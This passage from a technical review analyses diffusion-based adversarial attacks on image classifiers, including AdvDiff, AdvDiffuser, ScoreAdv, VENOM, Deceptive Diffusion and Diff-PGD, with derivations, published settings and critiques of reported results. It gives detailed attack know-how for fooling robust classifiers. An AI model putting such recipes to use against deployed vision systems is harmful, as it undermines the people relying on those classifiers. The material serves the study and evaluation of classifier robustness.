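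$$p(x_T \mid \tilde y) = p(x_T \mid x_0)\,\frac{p(\tilde y \mid x_T, x_0)}{p(\tilde y \mid x_0)}.$$

(Strictly, the left-hand side should also condition on $x_0$.) They then approximate the logarithm of the fraction by a straight line around the clean image:

$$\log p_f(\tilde y \mid x_T) - \log p_f(\tilde y \mid x_0) \approx (x_T - x_0)^\top \nabla_{x_0} \log p_f(\tilde y \mid x_0).$$

The starting noise is too far from the clean image for this linear approximation to be accurate. If pixel values run from $-1$ to 1, the typical difference between $x_T$ and $x_0$ is at least 1 per pixel, half the full range. For a 28×28 image of a digit, the Euclidean distance is 28 or more. The approximation in a single denoising step covers a distance between about 0.3 and 4 on the schedule of Ho and colleagues. The approximated log-probability can also rise above zero, which would mean a probability greater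 than 1.

The derivation also has a problem before the approximation. The label belongs to the finished image, so once $x_0$ is known, the starting noise adds no information about the label. Then $p(\tilde y \mid x_T, x_0) = p(\tilde y \mid x_0)$, the fraction equals 1, and Bayes' rule gives no shift. The shift appears only because the derivation replaces $p(\tilde y \mid x_T, x_0)$ with the classifier's probability for $x_T$, which is pure noise.

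With the deterministic sampler, DDIM, the update has a better justification. There the starting noise fixes the finished image, $x_0 = F(x_T)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x_T} \log p_f(\tilde y \mid F(x_T)) = J^\top \nabla_{x_0} \log p_f(\tilde y \mid x_0),$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$ through every denoising step. AdvDiff's update amounts to replacing $J$ with the identity matrix. Write $g$ for the gradient at the finished image. Moving the noise by $a g$ changes the log-probability by about $a\, g^\top J g$, so the shortcut helps whenever that quantity is positive.

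It is always positive if the images follow a Gaussian distribution and the sampler takes very small steps. In that case, $F$ scales each independent direction by the images' standard deviation in that direction. It therefore mostly preserves a shift toward a common kind of variation, such as a brighter background, and mostly removes a shift along a fine pixel pattern, where natural images vary very little. Real images are not Gaussian, but the calculation suggests why the shortcut can work and why it may be less useful for producing hidden perturbations.

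*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) describes the same kind of shortcut, called "skip gradient". The shortcut multiplies the gradient at the end of the process by a constant, which saves memory by not differentiating through all the steps.

With DDPM, the starting noise has little influence on the finished image, because every later step adds more noise. In an ideal DDPM sampler, $x_T$ and $x_0$ are related as in the forward process, where the image has a weight of about 0.006 in $x_T$. Moving $x_T$ by $a g$ then has about the same effect as guidance toward $\tilde y$ with a scale of $0.006a$. A 500-step schedule between the same two values of $\beta_t$ would raise that to $0.08a$, which is still weak. So when AdvDiff runs with DDPM, most of the benefit of repeated passes probably comes from having more tries. Setting $a=0$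 with $N$ unchanged would test this.

The formula in the main text also differs from the algorithm. The formula adds noise to the finished image again and then shifts the result, so each pass is almost a fresh start. The algorithm shifts the previous starting noise, so the shifts add up. With $N$ passes, the algorithm uses only $N-1$ shifts because no pass follows the last one, so noise sampling guidance has no effect at $N=1$.

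### The DDIM version and the published settings

With DDIM, the gradient goes into the predicted noise, as in ordinary classifier guidance:

$$\hat\varepsilon_t = \tilde\varepsilon_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p_f(\tilde y \mid x_t).$$

The printed algorithm lists $s$ among its inputs but omits it from this formula, so a literal implementation is equivalent to setting $s=1$. The natural correction is to restore $s$ in front of the gradient.

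Dai and colleagues suggest something else. They write the guided DDIM step as the plain step plus $C\,\nabla\log p_f(\tilde y \mid x_t)$ and say that one can replace $C$ with the guidance scale. Working out the algebra gives

$$C_t = (1-\bar\alpha_t)\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}} - \sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})},$$

where $t-1$ stands for the next step the sampler visits. This is not a constant. With 200 evenly spaced steps on the schedule of Ho and colleagues, $C_t$ falls from 0.052 at the first step to 0.0007 at the last. Replacing it with $s=0.7$ would make the push 14 times as strong as in the printed algorithm at the start and 1,000 times as strong at the end. Multiplying it by 0.7 would weaken the push by 30% throughout. Anyone reproducing the attack needs to know which version produced the published images.

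Halfway through sampling, the same gradient and scale move the image about half as far with DDIM as with DDPM, because $C_t$ is 0.026, while the variances of the five original steps that it covers add up to 0.050. The DDIM algorithm also drops $\bar\sigma_T^2$ from the update of the starting noise, but this is harmless because that variance is practically 1.

Dai and colleagues tested AdvDiff on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on ImageNet, with these settings:

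| | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | Pixel-space DDPM | Latent diffusion model |
| Sampler | DDPM | DDIM |
| Denoising steps | 500 | 200 |
| Passes $N$ | 10 | 5 |
| Step scale $s$ | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Starting-noise scale $a$ | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Target classifiers | LeNet5, ResNet18 | ResNet50, WideResNet50-2 |

The supplement also lists a "noise sampling step" of (0, 0.5] for MNIST and (0, 0.2] for ImageNet but doesn't explain the term. It may mean that AdvDiff applies the guidance only in the last half of the denoising steps for MNIST and the last fifth for ImageNet.

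A latent diffusion model denoises a compressed code, and a separate decoder turns the finished code into pixels. Dai and colleagues chose this type of model for ImageNet partly because a plain DDPM performed poorly there. The target classifier accepts only pixels, so the gradient has to pass back through the decoder. Neither printed algorithm includes the decoder.

The choice also weakens one of the paper's arguments against GANs, that AdvDiff perturbs high-dimensional images while GAN attacks perturb low-dimensional codes. In the ImageNet runs, AdvDiff also perturbs a code, although one with far more dimensions than a GAN's.

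### Log-probability gradients and PGD steps

Earlier diffusion attacks such as AdvDiffuser add PGD-like steps to the denoising process. Dai and colleagues argue that these steps disturb a process designed to sample from a particular distribution, whereas a log-probability gradient follows it. They also argue that denoising removes much of an added perturbation, so a PGD-based attack has to add a larger one, which lowers image quality.

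A targeted PGD step and an AdvDiff step computed at the same image start from the same vector, $\nabla\log p_f(\tilde y \mid x)$, because the usual PGD loss is cross-entropy, which for a single label is the negative log-probability of that label. PGD then keeps only the signs of the vector's entries or divides the vector by its length, and projects the updated image back inside a distance limit. AdvDiff multiplies the vector by $s\sigma_t^2$.

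*VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025), a successor to AdvDiff, describes its own step as similar to FGSM but without the norm constraint. FGSM is a one-step attack closely related to PGD.

How the attack scales the vector matters mathematically. If the image's density is $p(x)$ and the attacker wants to sample from $p(x)\,p_f(\tilde y \mid x)^s$, the score of the new density is the old score plus $s\nabla\log p_f(\tilde y \mid x)$. The signs of a gradient are generally not the gradient of any function, so adding them to the old score generally doesn't give the score of any density. The argument holds to that extent, and it explains why the added vector should shrink as the classifier becomes confident in $\tilde y$, whereas a sign step stays the same size.

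But the mathematics covers only one small step and assumes a correct probability for the label at that noise level. An ordinary classifier does not provide that probability, so no theorem guarantees that the whole chain of steps ends at the intended density. Gradients from an ordinary classifier also often look like noise, and the denoising network will tend to remove such a pattern whichever formula set its size, so the point about denoising does not separate the two methods either.

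A more practical reason to expect good images from AdvDiff is that its pushes can be small compared with the noise the sampler already adds. The push on a pixel is $s\,\sigma_t$ times the gradient there, measured in standard deviations of that noise. With $s=0.5$ and the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the push stays below one standard deviation if the pixel's gradient is below about 14 at the first step and 200 at the last. The network then receives images close to those it learned to denoise. An attacker could keep PGD steps equally small, so comparing the two methods at equal total displacement would test the argument more cleanly.

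Dai and colleagues report better image quality for AdvDiff than for DiffAttack and their own implementation of AdvDiffuser. Both of those attacks are untargeted, so the fairer comparison is with untargeted AdvDiff, which also uses a log-probability gradient. Its FID of 22.8 is better than AdvDiffuser's 26.8 but worse than DiffAttack's 20.5, while targeted AdvDiff scores 16.2. In these tests, using a target seems to improve image quality more than using a log-probability gradient instead of a PGD step.

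### Samplers that build on the update

The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) groups AdvDiff with attacks that guide the reverse process with a score or a classifier. The most similar attack is *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025), which keeps both of AdvDiff's formulas, including the expansion that treats the starting noise as close to the clean image. *ScoreAdv* runs a pixel-space diffusion model for 1,000 steps, with $N=3$, a step scale of 0.3 and a starting-noise scale of 0.8.

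ScoreAdv's main addition is an optional reference photograph. A method called ScoreCAM finds the regions that the target classifier relies on for the true label. It masks the photograph with each of the classifier's internal activation maps and measures how high the true label still scores. The result is a map $m$ with larger values in the more important regions. After each guided step, ScoreAdv adds the appropriate amount of noise to the photograph and blends it in:

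$$x_{t-1} = \tilde x_{t-1} \odot (1-m) + x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1} \odot m.$$

Here $\tilde x_{t-1}$ is the guided image and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The photograph has no noise left at the last step, so the finished image is identical to the photograph wherever $m=1$. The adversarial changes remain mainly in regions that have less influence on the classifier's output. This should help preserve the true label, provided the classifier relies on the object and not on its background.

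Huang and Tang compared the two attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The transfer columns give the average success rate of the same images against nine other classifiers:

| Classifier attacked | AdvDiff success | ScoreAdv success | AdvDiff transfer | ScoreAdv transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 97.6% | 49.7% | 51.2% |
| VGG19 | 94.7% | 100.0% | 43.7% | 50.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 91.4% | 93.4% | 44.4% | 49.8% |
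| ViT-B | 90.1% | 88.7% | 50.3% | 57.3% |

ScoreAdv does better in most cells, but the gains are uneven. For images made against VGG19, about 70% of the improvement in transfer comes from two classifiers, both MLP-Mixers. AdvDiff's 92.1% success rate on ResNet-50 is also well below the 99.8% Dai and colleagues report, though they counted any wrong label as a success and used a different diffusion model.

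Huang and Tang's ablation compares ScoreCAM with two other ways of finding important regions, but not with a run that uses no photograph, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the photograph. They also claim the best image quality for ScoreAdv, but their quality table omits AdvDiff. The closest competitor in the table is AdvDiffuser, with an FID of 45.4 against ScoreAdv's 44.9.

Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues object that AdvDiff's gradients are uncontrolled and leave its images too heavily perturbed. VENOM uses the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, so the attacker can describe the picture in words. At each step it computes the same log-probability gradient but adds a running average to the latent code:

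$$v_t = \beta v_{t+1} + (1-\beta)\,\nabla\log p_f(\tilde y \mid x_{t-1}), \qquad z^*_{t-1} = z_{t-1} + s\,v_t.$$

Here $\beta$ is a momentum coefficient, unrelated to the noise schedule, and $x_{t-1}$ is the decoded image. The guidance switches off once the classifier gives the adversarial label and switches back on if later denoising changes that label. After two failed attempts, it stays on.

VENOM drops the factor $\sigma_t^2$, so its step no longer follows from the derivation, but the late steps, where the classifier can recognize the image, get as much weight as the early ones. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues report nearly 100% success against the attacked classifier and better images than earlier methods. If these results hold up, the exact form of AdvDiff's step is not essential to good results. However, Huang and Tang found that VENOM's images transfer much less well to other classifiers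 than AdvDiff's. Images made against ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B 17.2% of the time with VENOM and 40.4% with AdvDiff.

While preparing VENOM, Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues generated images from ImageNet class names without an attack, and ResNet-50 labelled only 40% of them correctly. Removing ambiguous names, such as "drake", left 466 of the 1,000 classes and raised the figure to 72%. An untargeted attack on the remaining classes would therefore have a 28% success rate before adding any gradient. A targeted attack avoids most of this problem because an accidental error seldom produces the chosen label.

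Two other methods from 2025 combine guidance at each step with a second kind of optimization. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* uses the skip gradient to move the starting latent and also guides each denoising step with momentum. Like AdvDiff, it adjusts both the starting point and the individual steps, but it can give the classifier a less noisy input.

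*TRAIL* (2025) first adapts the diffusion model to a given image, whereas AdvDiff leaves the model unchanged. TRAIL then adds noise to the image for $t^*$ steps and denoises it with the adversarial gradient. It also provides a high-probability bound on how far the reconstruction can move from the original latent code. The bound loosens as $t^*$ grows, and a more effective attack needs a larger $t^*$.

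AdvDiff's update requires the target classifier's parameters. The attack by Chen, Cheng and colleagues can only query the target classifier, but it can replace the classifier's gradient with the diffusion model's own guidance toward the classifier's runner-up class.

This guidance steers sampling toward images that resemble the runner-up class, as the diffusion model represents it, but it contains no information about where the target classifier errs. That information has to come from a separate update of the latent code, which uses the scores the target classifier returns.

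## Running a small bounded attack at each step in AdvDiffuser

AdvDiffuser, which Chen, Gao and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2023, runs a short PGD attack inside every denoising step. It denoises the image once, searches a small ball around the result for a version that the target classifier misclassifies, and passes that version to the next step. Dai and colleagues objected to these PGD steps when they proposed AdvDiff.

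### The algorithm

The attacker chooses a true label $y$, a guidance scale $s$ between 0 and 1, and a maximum number of PGD iterations $I$. The diffusion model is conditional and uses classifier-free guidance toward $y$. Starting from pure noise, the procedure at step $t$ is:

1. Denoise the current image $\hat x_t$ to get $$z_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(\hat x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(\hat x_t,t,y)\right).$$
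2. Give $z_i$ to the target classifier. If its label differs from $y$, stop the attack for this step.
3. Otherwise move uphill on the loss for the true label and project back into the ball, $$z_{i+1} = \Pi_{\|z-z_0\|_2\le\epsilon_t}\big(z_i + \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{z_i} L(f(z_i),y))\big).$$
4. Repeat 2 and 3 up to $I$ times, then continue to step $t-1$ with the last $z$.

The loss $L$ is a normalized form of cross-entropy that two of the same authors had used in an earlier attack.

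Because of the stopping rule, the classifier's gradient changes the image only while the classifier still labels it correctly. This keeps the changes small and also affects which denoising steps contribute most to the attack. If the next denoising step restores the correct label, PGD starts again. But the algorithm doesn't check the image after the last PGD update, and it returns the finished image whether or not it fools the classifier. Anyone running the attack has to classify the finished images again to count the failed attacks.

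An implementer also has to fill two gaps in the printed algorithm. Line 1 omits the fresh noise that the paper's equations add to the mean of the denoising step. The PGD update has no step size, so every pixel value moves by a full unit. On a 256×256 colour image, this is a move of length 443, which the projection then cuts back to a ball of radius about 0.02 or less. Each iteration therefore lands on the surface of the ball in the direction of the latest gradient signs, regardless of earlier iterations. The gradient hardly changes within so small a ball, so 25 iterations would do about the same as one. A step size of some fraction of $\epsilon_t$ would be the usual choice.

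### How large the ball is

The radius follows the noise schedule, $\epsilon_t = s\beta_t$, so the ball is largest when the image is mostly noise and shrinks as the image becomes clear. Chen and colleagues chose this radius so that each push is smaller than the noise the diffusion model uses.

The radius in numbers depends on the schedule, which the main article does not give. The $\beta_t$ of Ho and colleagues, from 0.0001 to 0.02, are meant for 1,000 steps. With only 100 steps, the same values would leave the original image with a weight of about 0.6 at the end of the forward process, so sampling could not start from pure noise. The usual remedy is to multiply $\beta_t$ by 1,000 divided by the number of steps. With that assumption, the published settings give these radii:

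| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising steps | 100 | 400 |
| Guidance scale $s$ | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| PGD iterations per step, at most | 1 | 25 |
| $\beta_t$, first to last denoising step | 0.2 to 0.001 | 0.05 to 0.00025 |
| Radius at the first denoising step | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Radius halfway | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Radius at the last denoising step | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The scale is four times as large for ImageNet, but the radii are the same because each of the 400 steps has a quarter of the noise. What differs is the number of pushes. (Using the slightly smaller variance $\tilde\beta_t$ in place of $\beta_t$ would change little until the last few steps, where the ball would shrink to nothing.)

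These radii look too small to explain the results. A push of length 0.02, spread evenly over the 196,608 pixel values of a 256×256 colour image, changes each value by less than a hundredth of one brightness level on the scale of 0 to 255. If all 400 pushes pointed the same way and denoising removed none of them, they would add up to about 1.2 levels per value. Conventional attacks that can change every value by up to 4 levels leave the robust ImageNet classifiers in the paper with 29% to 38% accuracy, while AdvDiffuser leaves them with less than 1%. Denoising can amplify some pushes, since a small change early on may determine how a shape develops, but the amplification would have to be large to explain this difference.

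One possible explanation is that the implementation measured distance per pixel value, as a root mean square. The radius would then be 443 times as large on ImageNet, and the first push would be about 2.5 levels. Comparing the push with the diffusion model's noise would also make sense, because the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ per value and the push would be $s\sqrt{\beta_t}$ times that, or at most 9% of it. This is a guess, which the released code should confirm or rule out.

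Chen and colleagues describe AdvDiffuser as open source, but its GitHub repository most likely held no code to run as of late 2024. Their account, lafeat, listed the repository with no programming language and a last update in July 2023. GitHub normally displays the main language of any code it recognizes, and it showed Python for the account's five other repositories. On the conference website, their abstract still ends with "Link to follow" where the project page should be. Dai and colleagues, who used the official code for another attack in their comparison, wrote their own version of AdvDiffuser. Results for AdvDiffuser in other papers may therefore come from attacks with a different radius.

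### What denoising removes

Chen and colleagues argue that a network trained to denoise will remove conspicuous adversarial noise while leaving the image able to fool the classifier. A calculation like the one for AdvDiff's starting noise, again with Gaussian images, shows when this can work. Take a direction in pixel space along which natural images have variance $v$, and push the partly denoised image a small distance in that direction. If the network is ideal, the fraction of the push that reaches the finished image is

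$$\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,v}{\bar\alpha_t v + 1 - \bar\alpha_t}.$$

When $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$, with about a quarter of the schedule left, a push along a direction with $v = 1$ keeps 71% of its size, while a push along a fine pixel pattern with $v = 0.001$ keeps 0.14%. Very near the end, when $\bar\alpha_t = 0.999$, there is little noise left to remove, so the first push keeps nearly all of its size and the second keeps half.

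The shrinking ball suits this well because it allows large perturbations while denoising can still remove unnatural patterns, and only small ones in the last steps, when such patterns would stay in the image. PGD runs again after each denoising step, so whatever survives can build up over many steps. However, the calculation does not show that the part of a perturbation that survives is the part that fools the classifier. PGD computes its direction from the classifier alone, so most of a perturbation may be wasted.

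When Chen and colleagues amplified the differences between photographs and attacked images, the changes followed the shapes in the picture. A conventional attack in the same comparison left fine-grained noise, most visible in plain areas such as sky. These are selected examples, and *SemDiff* (2025), which proposes a competing attack, describes the results of both AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser as visually unnatural, with visible local perturbations.

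### Keeping the main object of a photograph

AdvDiffuser can also start with a labelled photograph $x$. It first computes a mask with Grad-CAM, a method for finding the parts of an image that raise a classifier's score for a given class. Grad-CAM weights the classifier's internal activation maps by the gradient of that score, adds them up and keeps the positive part. AdvDiffuser scales the result to between 0 and 1 to get the mask $m$, which is close to 1 in the parts of the image that most raise the target classifier's score for the true label. These parts are usually on the main object.

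After the PGD attack at each step, the algorithm uses a mask $m$ to blend a noised copy of the photograph into the attacked image $z$, with weight $m$ on the photograph and $1-m$ on $z$. Chen and colleagues want the attack to change background textures and minor objects and leave the main object alone. This makes the attack harder, because the mask protects the regions that most affect the classifier's score. ScoreAdv later kept the same blend and changed only how the mask is computed.

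Because blending happens at every step, even a small mask value has a large effect. Where $m = 0.01$, each blend removes 1% of the difference between the generated image and the noised photograph. After 400 steps, blending alone has reduced an early difference to 2% of its size. Adversarial changes can therefore remain only where the mask is practically zero, or if PGD makes them late. This may be why the finished images stay so close to their photographs even though the printed algorithm starts from pure noise in this mode too.

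Intermediate mask values reduce the noise in the blended image. Where $m=0.5$, the blend averages two images with independent noise, so the noise has only 71% of the standard deviation that the diffusion model was trained for at that step. The model may then remove real detail along with the noise.

The mask comes from the target classifier, so two classifiers attacked on the same photograph get different masks. A classifier whose evidence is spread over a larger area leaves the attack less room to change the image, so part of a difference in success rates may come from the masks. Testers comparing classifiers could remove this problem by using one fixed mask per photograph, drawn by a person or computed with a third model.

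### Attack results

For images generated from scratch, Chen and colleagues used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, to compare AdvDiffuser with Song and colleagues' AC-GAN attack. The target was a gender classifier that Song and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples. It correctly classified 97.3% of ordinary photographs and 76.5% of photographs altered by a PGD attack with a limit of 8/255.

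| | AC-GAN | AdvDiffuser |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 91.1% | 99.1% |
| FID | 15.6 | 8.4 |
| Seconds per image | 23.6 | 12.8 |

The better FID shows that the diffusion attack makes more realistic faces than the GAN attack, but diffusion models usually make more realistic images than older GANs even without an attack. Comparing each attack's FID with that of the same generator's unattacked images would show how much the attack reduces quality. The requested gender serves as the true label in the success rate, and the main article reports no check by people that the faces match it. The examples are faces generated as female that the classifier labels male. Some could also look male to people, especially since the gradient of a robust classifier tends to add visible features of the wrong class.

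With photographs, the labels are on firmer ground. Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs and compared AdvDiffuser with two forms of the geometry-aware (GA) attack, which won a 2021 competition for unrestricted attacks. GA-PGD looks for the smallest distance limit at which PGD succeeds. The accuracies below are those that remain under attack, and the last three columns describe AdvDiffuser's images:

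| Target classifier | Best known attack within 4/255 | GA-PGD | AdvDiffuser | LPIPS | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.03 | 0.99 | 20.9 |
| Robust WideResNet-50-2 | 38.1% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.97 | 26.7 |
| Robust ResNet-50 (Salman) | 34.9% | 5.6% | 0.2% | 0.05 | 0.97 | 27.2 |
| Robust ResNet-50 (Engstrom) | 29.2% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.05 | 0.98 | 25.9 |

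GA-PGD's images had an LPIPS of 0.24 to 0.34 and an FID of 39 to 50, so AdvDiffuser's were much closer to the photographs. They also fooled the robust classifiers more often. AdvDiffuser also did better on curves of image quality against success rate. Some of its advantage in LPIPS and SSIM may come from the mask, which copies the photograph back in, rather than from the diffusion model. Applying the same mask to GA-PGD would show how much.

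Remaining accuracy is a share of all the photographs, including those that the classifier got wrong before the attack, so it is not exactly 100% minus the attack's success rate. The difference is small here, because even if a robust classifier initially labelled only 65% of the photographs correctly, a fall to 0.5% would mean that the attack changed more than 99% of those correct labels.

The CIFAR-10 results are captioned as attack success rates, but the table's columns are consistent with each other only if they all show the accuracy remaining after an attack. The values for AdvDiffuser are 0.27% on a normally trained classifier and 9.81%, 11.10% and 11.77% on three robust ones. If these were success rates, the attack would almost always fail, and would fail most often on the classifier with no defence. The same table lists the best known robust accuracies for a Euclidean limit of 0.5,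 which are 0% for the normal classifier and 80% to 82% for the robust ones.

On that reading, AdvDiffuser fooled the robust CIFAR-10 classifiers on about 88% to 90% of images. GA-PGD was far less effective, leaving them with 80% to 83% accuracy. In their abstract, Chen and colleagues claim a success rate of "near 100%" against the most robust models on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. That claim fits the ImageNet results but is too high for CIFAR-10.

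Huang and Tang also found lower success rates on ordinary ImageNet classifiers: 91.4% for ResNet-50, 94.0% for VGG19 and 89.1% for Inception-v3. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the attack reduced the accuracy of their normally trained classifier to zero. The gap does not show that either result is wrong, because the classifiers and settings differ, and the implementations may differ too.

### Training a diffusion model on attacked images

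AdvDiffuser needs the target classifier throughout sampling. With the ImageNet settings, generating one image can take up to 10,000 classifier gradients, though the stopping rule will usually reduce this number. In *Deceptive Diffusion*, Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024) instead ran PGD on existing images, trained a diffusion model on the results, and then sampled from it in the ordinary way, without classifier gradients.

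Beerens and colleagues tested their method on MNIST with a small convolutional classifier that had 99.02% accuracy. An untargeted PGD attack, limited to a Euclidean distance of 2 (on pixel values from 0 to 1), succeeded on 86.5% of the 60,000 training images. They kept the 51,918 successful adversarial images, labelled each with its original digit, and trained a conditional diffusion model on them. They then generated 100 images of each digit, and the classifier gave 93.6% of them a label other than the requested digit.

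The 93.6% success rate is higher than PGD's 86.5%, but the model was trained only on attacks that fooled the classifier, so its rate was 6.4 percentage points below that of its training data. As a control, which many diffusion attacks lack, Beerens and colleagues trained the same kind of model on clean digits, and the classifier gave 99.5% of its images the requested label. Ordinary generation errors can therefore explain very few of the successful attacks.

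The method works because the denoiser learns adversarial patterns as a normal part of images. A model trained on natural images has had little exposure to these patterns and tends to remove them as noise. Here every training image contains one, so the model reproduces them. The generated images also lead the classifier to make similar mistakes to those caused by the PGD images. For each digit, Beerens and colleagues compared how often the classifier chose each label for the two sets, and the correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.98. The model never received the wrong labels during training, so it must have learned the patterns that cause them from the images alone.

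The attack takes little compute per image but a lot to set up, because each new target classifier requires tens of thousands of PGD attacks and a newly trained diffusion model. Any flipped labels in the training set can also carry over to the generated images. A change of length 2 can visibly alter a small digit, and Beerens and colleagues show sample images but report no human labelling. They tested the method only on MNIST, where a diffusion model is easy to train and fine patterns are easy to reproduce.

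Image quality is also hard to judge from their measurements. They computed a version of FID with features from the classifier under attack, because Inception-V3 is poorly suited to such small images. The score worsens as the share of attacked training images rises, but the attack changes those features by design, so a worse score could mean either ugly digits or convincing ones that fool the classifier.

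In another experiment, Beerens and colleagues replaced only some of the clean training images with attacked ones, in steps of 20%. The classifier's accuracy on the generated images fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced. Someone who trains a diffusion model on poisoned data could therefore unintentionally generate adversarial images, and a robustness test that used that model's images as clean ones would have a false baseline.

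## Moving a given photograph with Diff-PGD and DiffAdvMAP

Diff-PGD applies PGD to a photograph, but passes the photograph through a short run of a diffusion model before classifying it. It adds no gradient at any denoising step. Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, designed it to favour changes that survive denoising, which should look less like added noise.

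### The algorithm

Diff-PGD runs the diffusion model using SDEdit (stochastic differential editing), which adds as much noise to an image as $K$ steps of the forward process would, then denoises it for $K$ steps. SDEdit can, for example, turn rough painted strokes into a realistic picture. A small $K$ keeps most of the original image, and the diffusion model redraws more of it as $K$ grows.

The attacker starts with a photograph $x$ and its true label $y$. Each iteration then has four parts:

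1. Draw fresh noise and run SDEdit on the current image $x^i$ to get a denoised version $x_0^i$.
2. Give $x_0^i$ to the target classifier and compute the loss $L$ for the true label.
3. Send the gradient of the loss back through the classifier and all $K$ denoising steps to $x^i$.
4. Move $x^i$ by one PGD step and project it back within $\epsilon$ of the photograph.

As a formula, with $\eta$ for the step size,

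$$x_0^i = \mathrm{SDEdit}(x^i, K), \qquad x^{i+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)}\Big(x^i + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^i} L(f(x_0^i), y)\big)\Big).$$

The superscript counts PGD iterations. Ordinary PGD has the same formula, except that the classifier receives $x^i$ instead of $x_0^i$.

After $n$ iterations the attack returns two images, the moved photograph $x^n$ and its denoised version $x_0^n$. The algorithm projects the photograph after every step, so $x^n$ stays within the distance bound. $x_0^n$ may exceed the bound because the algorithm does not project the image again after the last run of SDEdit. Xue and colleagues describe $x_0^n$ as the realistic output and $x^n$ as noisier but harder to purify.

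Only $x^n$ can therefore support a claim that a classifier fails within 16/255 of a photograph. But the attack optimizes the classifier's prediction for the denoised version, $x_0^n$, so $x^n$ itself may not fool the classifier. Testers should classify both images and report the results separately. They should also save the exact $x_0^n$ they classified, because running SDEdit on $x^n$ again draws new noise and may give a different label.

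Denoising alone can cause some errors, because SDEdit slightly changes even an unattacked photograph. Running SDEdit on the original photographs, with the same $K$ and no PGD, would show how many.

### Why the changes look smoother

By the chain rule, the gradient at the photograph is $J^\top \nabla_{x_0} L$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the denoised image with respect to the input. The Gaussian calculation used for AdvDiffuser gives the effect of $J$ for three DDIM steps that start 60 steps into the 1,000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues. A small change to the photograph keeps 97% of its size along a direction where natural images have variance 1, but only 6% along a fine pixel pattern with variance 0.001.

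Multiplying by $J^\top$ scales the gradient by the same factors, so fine patterns influence the direction of the PGD step about a seventeenth as much as broad ones. The sign operation then moves every pixel value by the full $\eta$, so the denoiser changes the pattern of the step but not its size.

Xue and colleagues show the differences between photographs and attacked images, amplified five times. PGD's changes are mostly fine noise with little relation to the object, whereas Diff-PGD's are smoother and follow local shapes. But the comparison uses $x_0^n$, the output of the last SDEdit run, which would smooth out fine noise however the attack had computed its gradient. Showing $x^n$ beside the PGD image would separate the effect of the gradient from the effect of that last run.

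They also surveyed 87 people, most of them unfamiliar with adversarial attacks. Each question showed a clean photograph with its PGD and Diff-PGD versions, and respondents chose all the images they found realistic. Respondents chose the Diff-PGD versions more often than the PGD versions. The survey covered only ten photographs and did not ask what the images showed.

### Settings and success rates

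For attacks on a whole photograph, Xue and colleagues mainly used a bound of 16/255, a step of 2/255 and 10 iterations. The bound is twice the common 8/255, and a pixel value that always moves in the same direction reaches it after eight iterations. SDEdit ran for three denoising steps of a 50-step DDIM schedule.

Three steps out of 50 cover 6% of the schedule, although Xue and colleagues say that 10% to 30% works well. They used stronger noise for other tasks. The table converts the settings into brightness levels on the scale of 0 to 255, again assuming the schedule of Ho and colleagues:

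| Task | Denoising steps | Share of schedule | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 3 of 50 | 6% | about 26 levels |
| Region of a photograph | 2 of 50 | 4% | about 18 levels |
| Region with a new style | 2 of 10 | 20% | about 74 levels |
| Printed patch | 2 of 10 | 20% | about 74 levels |

The attack may change a pixel value by at most 16 levels, and even the mildest setting adds noise with a standard deviation larger than that. So a perturbation can survive only if the denoiser treats it as part of the picture.

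In the main test, Xue and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 250 photographs drawn uniformly from ImageNet's validation set. They plot the success rate against the number of iterations and describe it as high with more than five. They give exact figures for the faster variant, which replaces $J$ with a constant. After 10 iterations, it succeeded on 99.6% of images at a bound of 16/255 and 98.8% at 8/255, and after 15 iterations, on 100% at both. Against the vision transformers ViT-base and BEiT-large, Diff-PGD succeeded on 100% and 99.6% of images respectively, at both bounds. It is unclear from the tables whether these rates are for $x^n$ or $x_0^n$.

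Such high rates are little evidence that Diff-PGD is a stronger attack than PGD, because Chen and colleagues found that conventional attacks with a bound of only 4/255 already reduced a normally trained ImageNet classifier to zero accuracy. Diff-PGD adds success after denoising, so the informative comparison is between its images and PGD's after both go through the same purification.

Xue and colleagues also report 100% success with a Euclidean bound of 16/255, which is hard to believe if the bound applies to the length of the whole perturbation. Such a perturbation, spread evenly over a 256×256 colour image, would change each value by about 0.04 of a brightness level, and rounding to whole levels would erase it. They may have measured distance per pixel value, as AdvDiffuser's implementation possibly did. Anyone comparing this result with other Euclidean attacks should check the code first.

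### Attacking a region, a style or a printed patch

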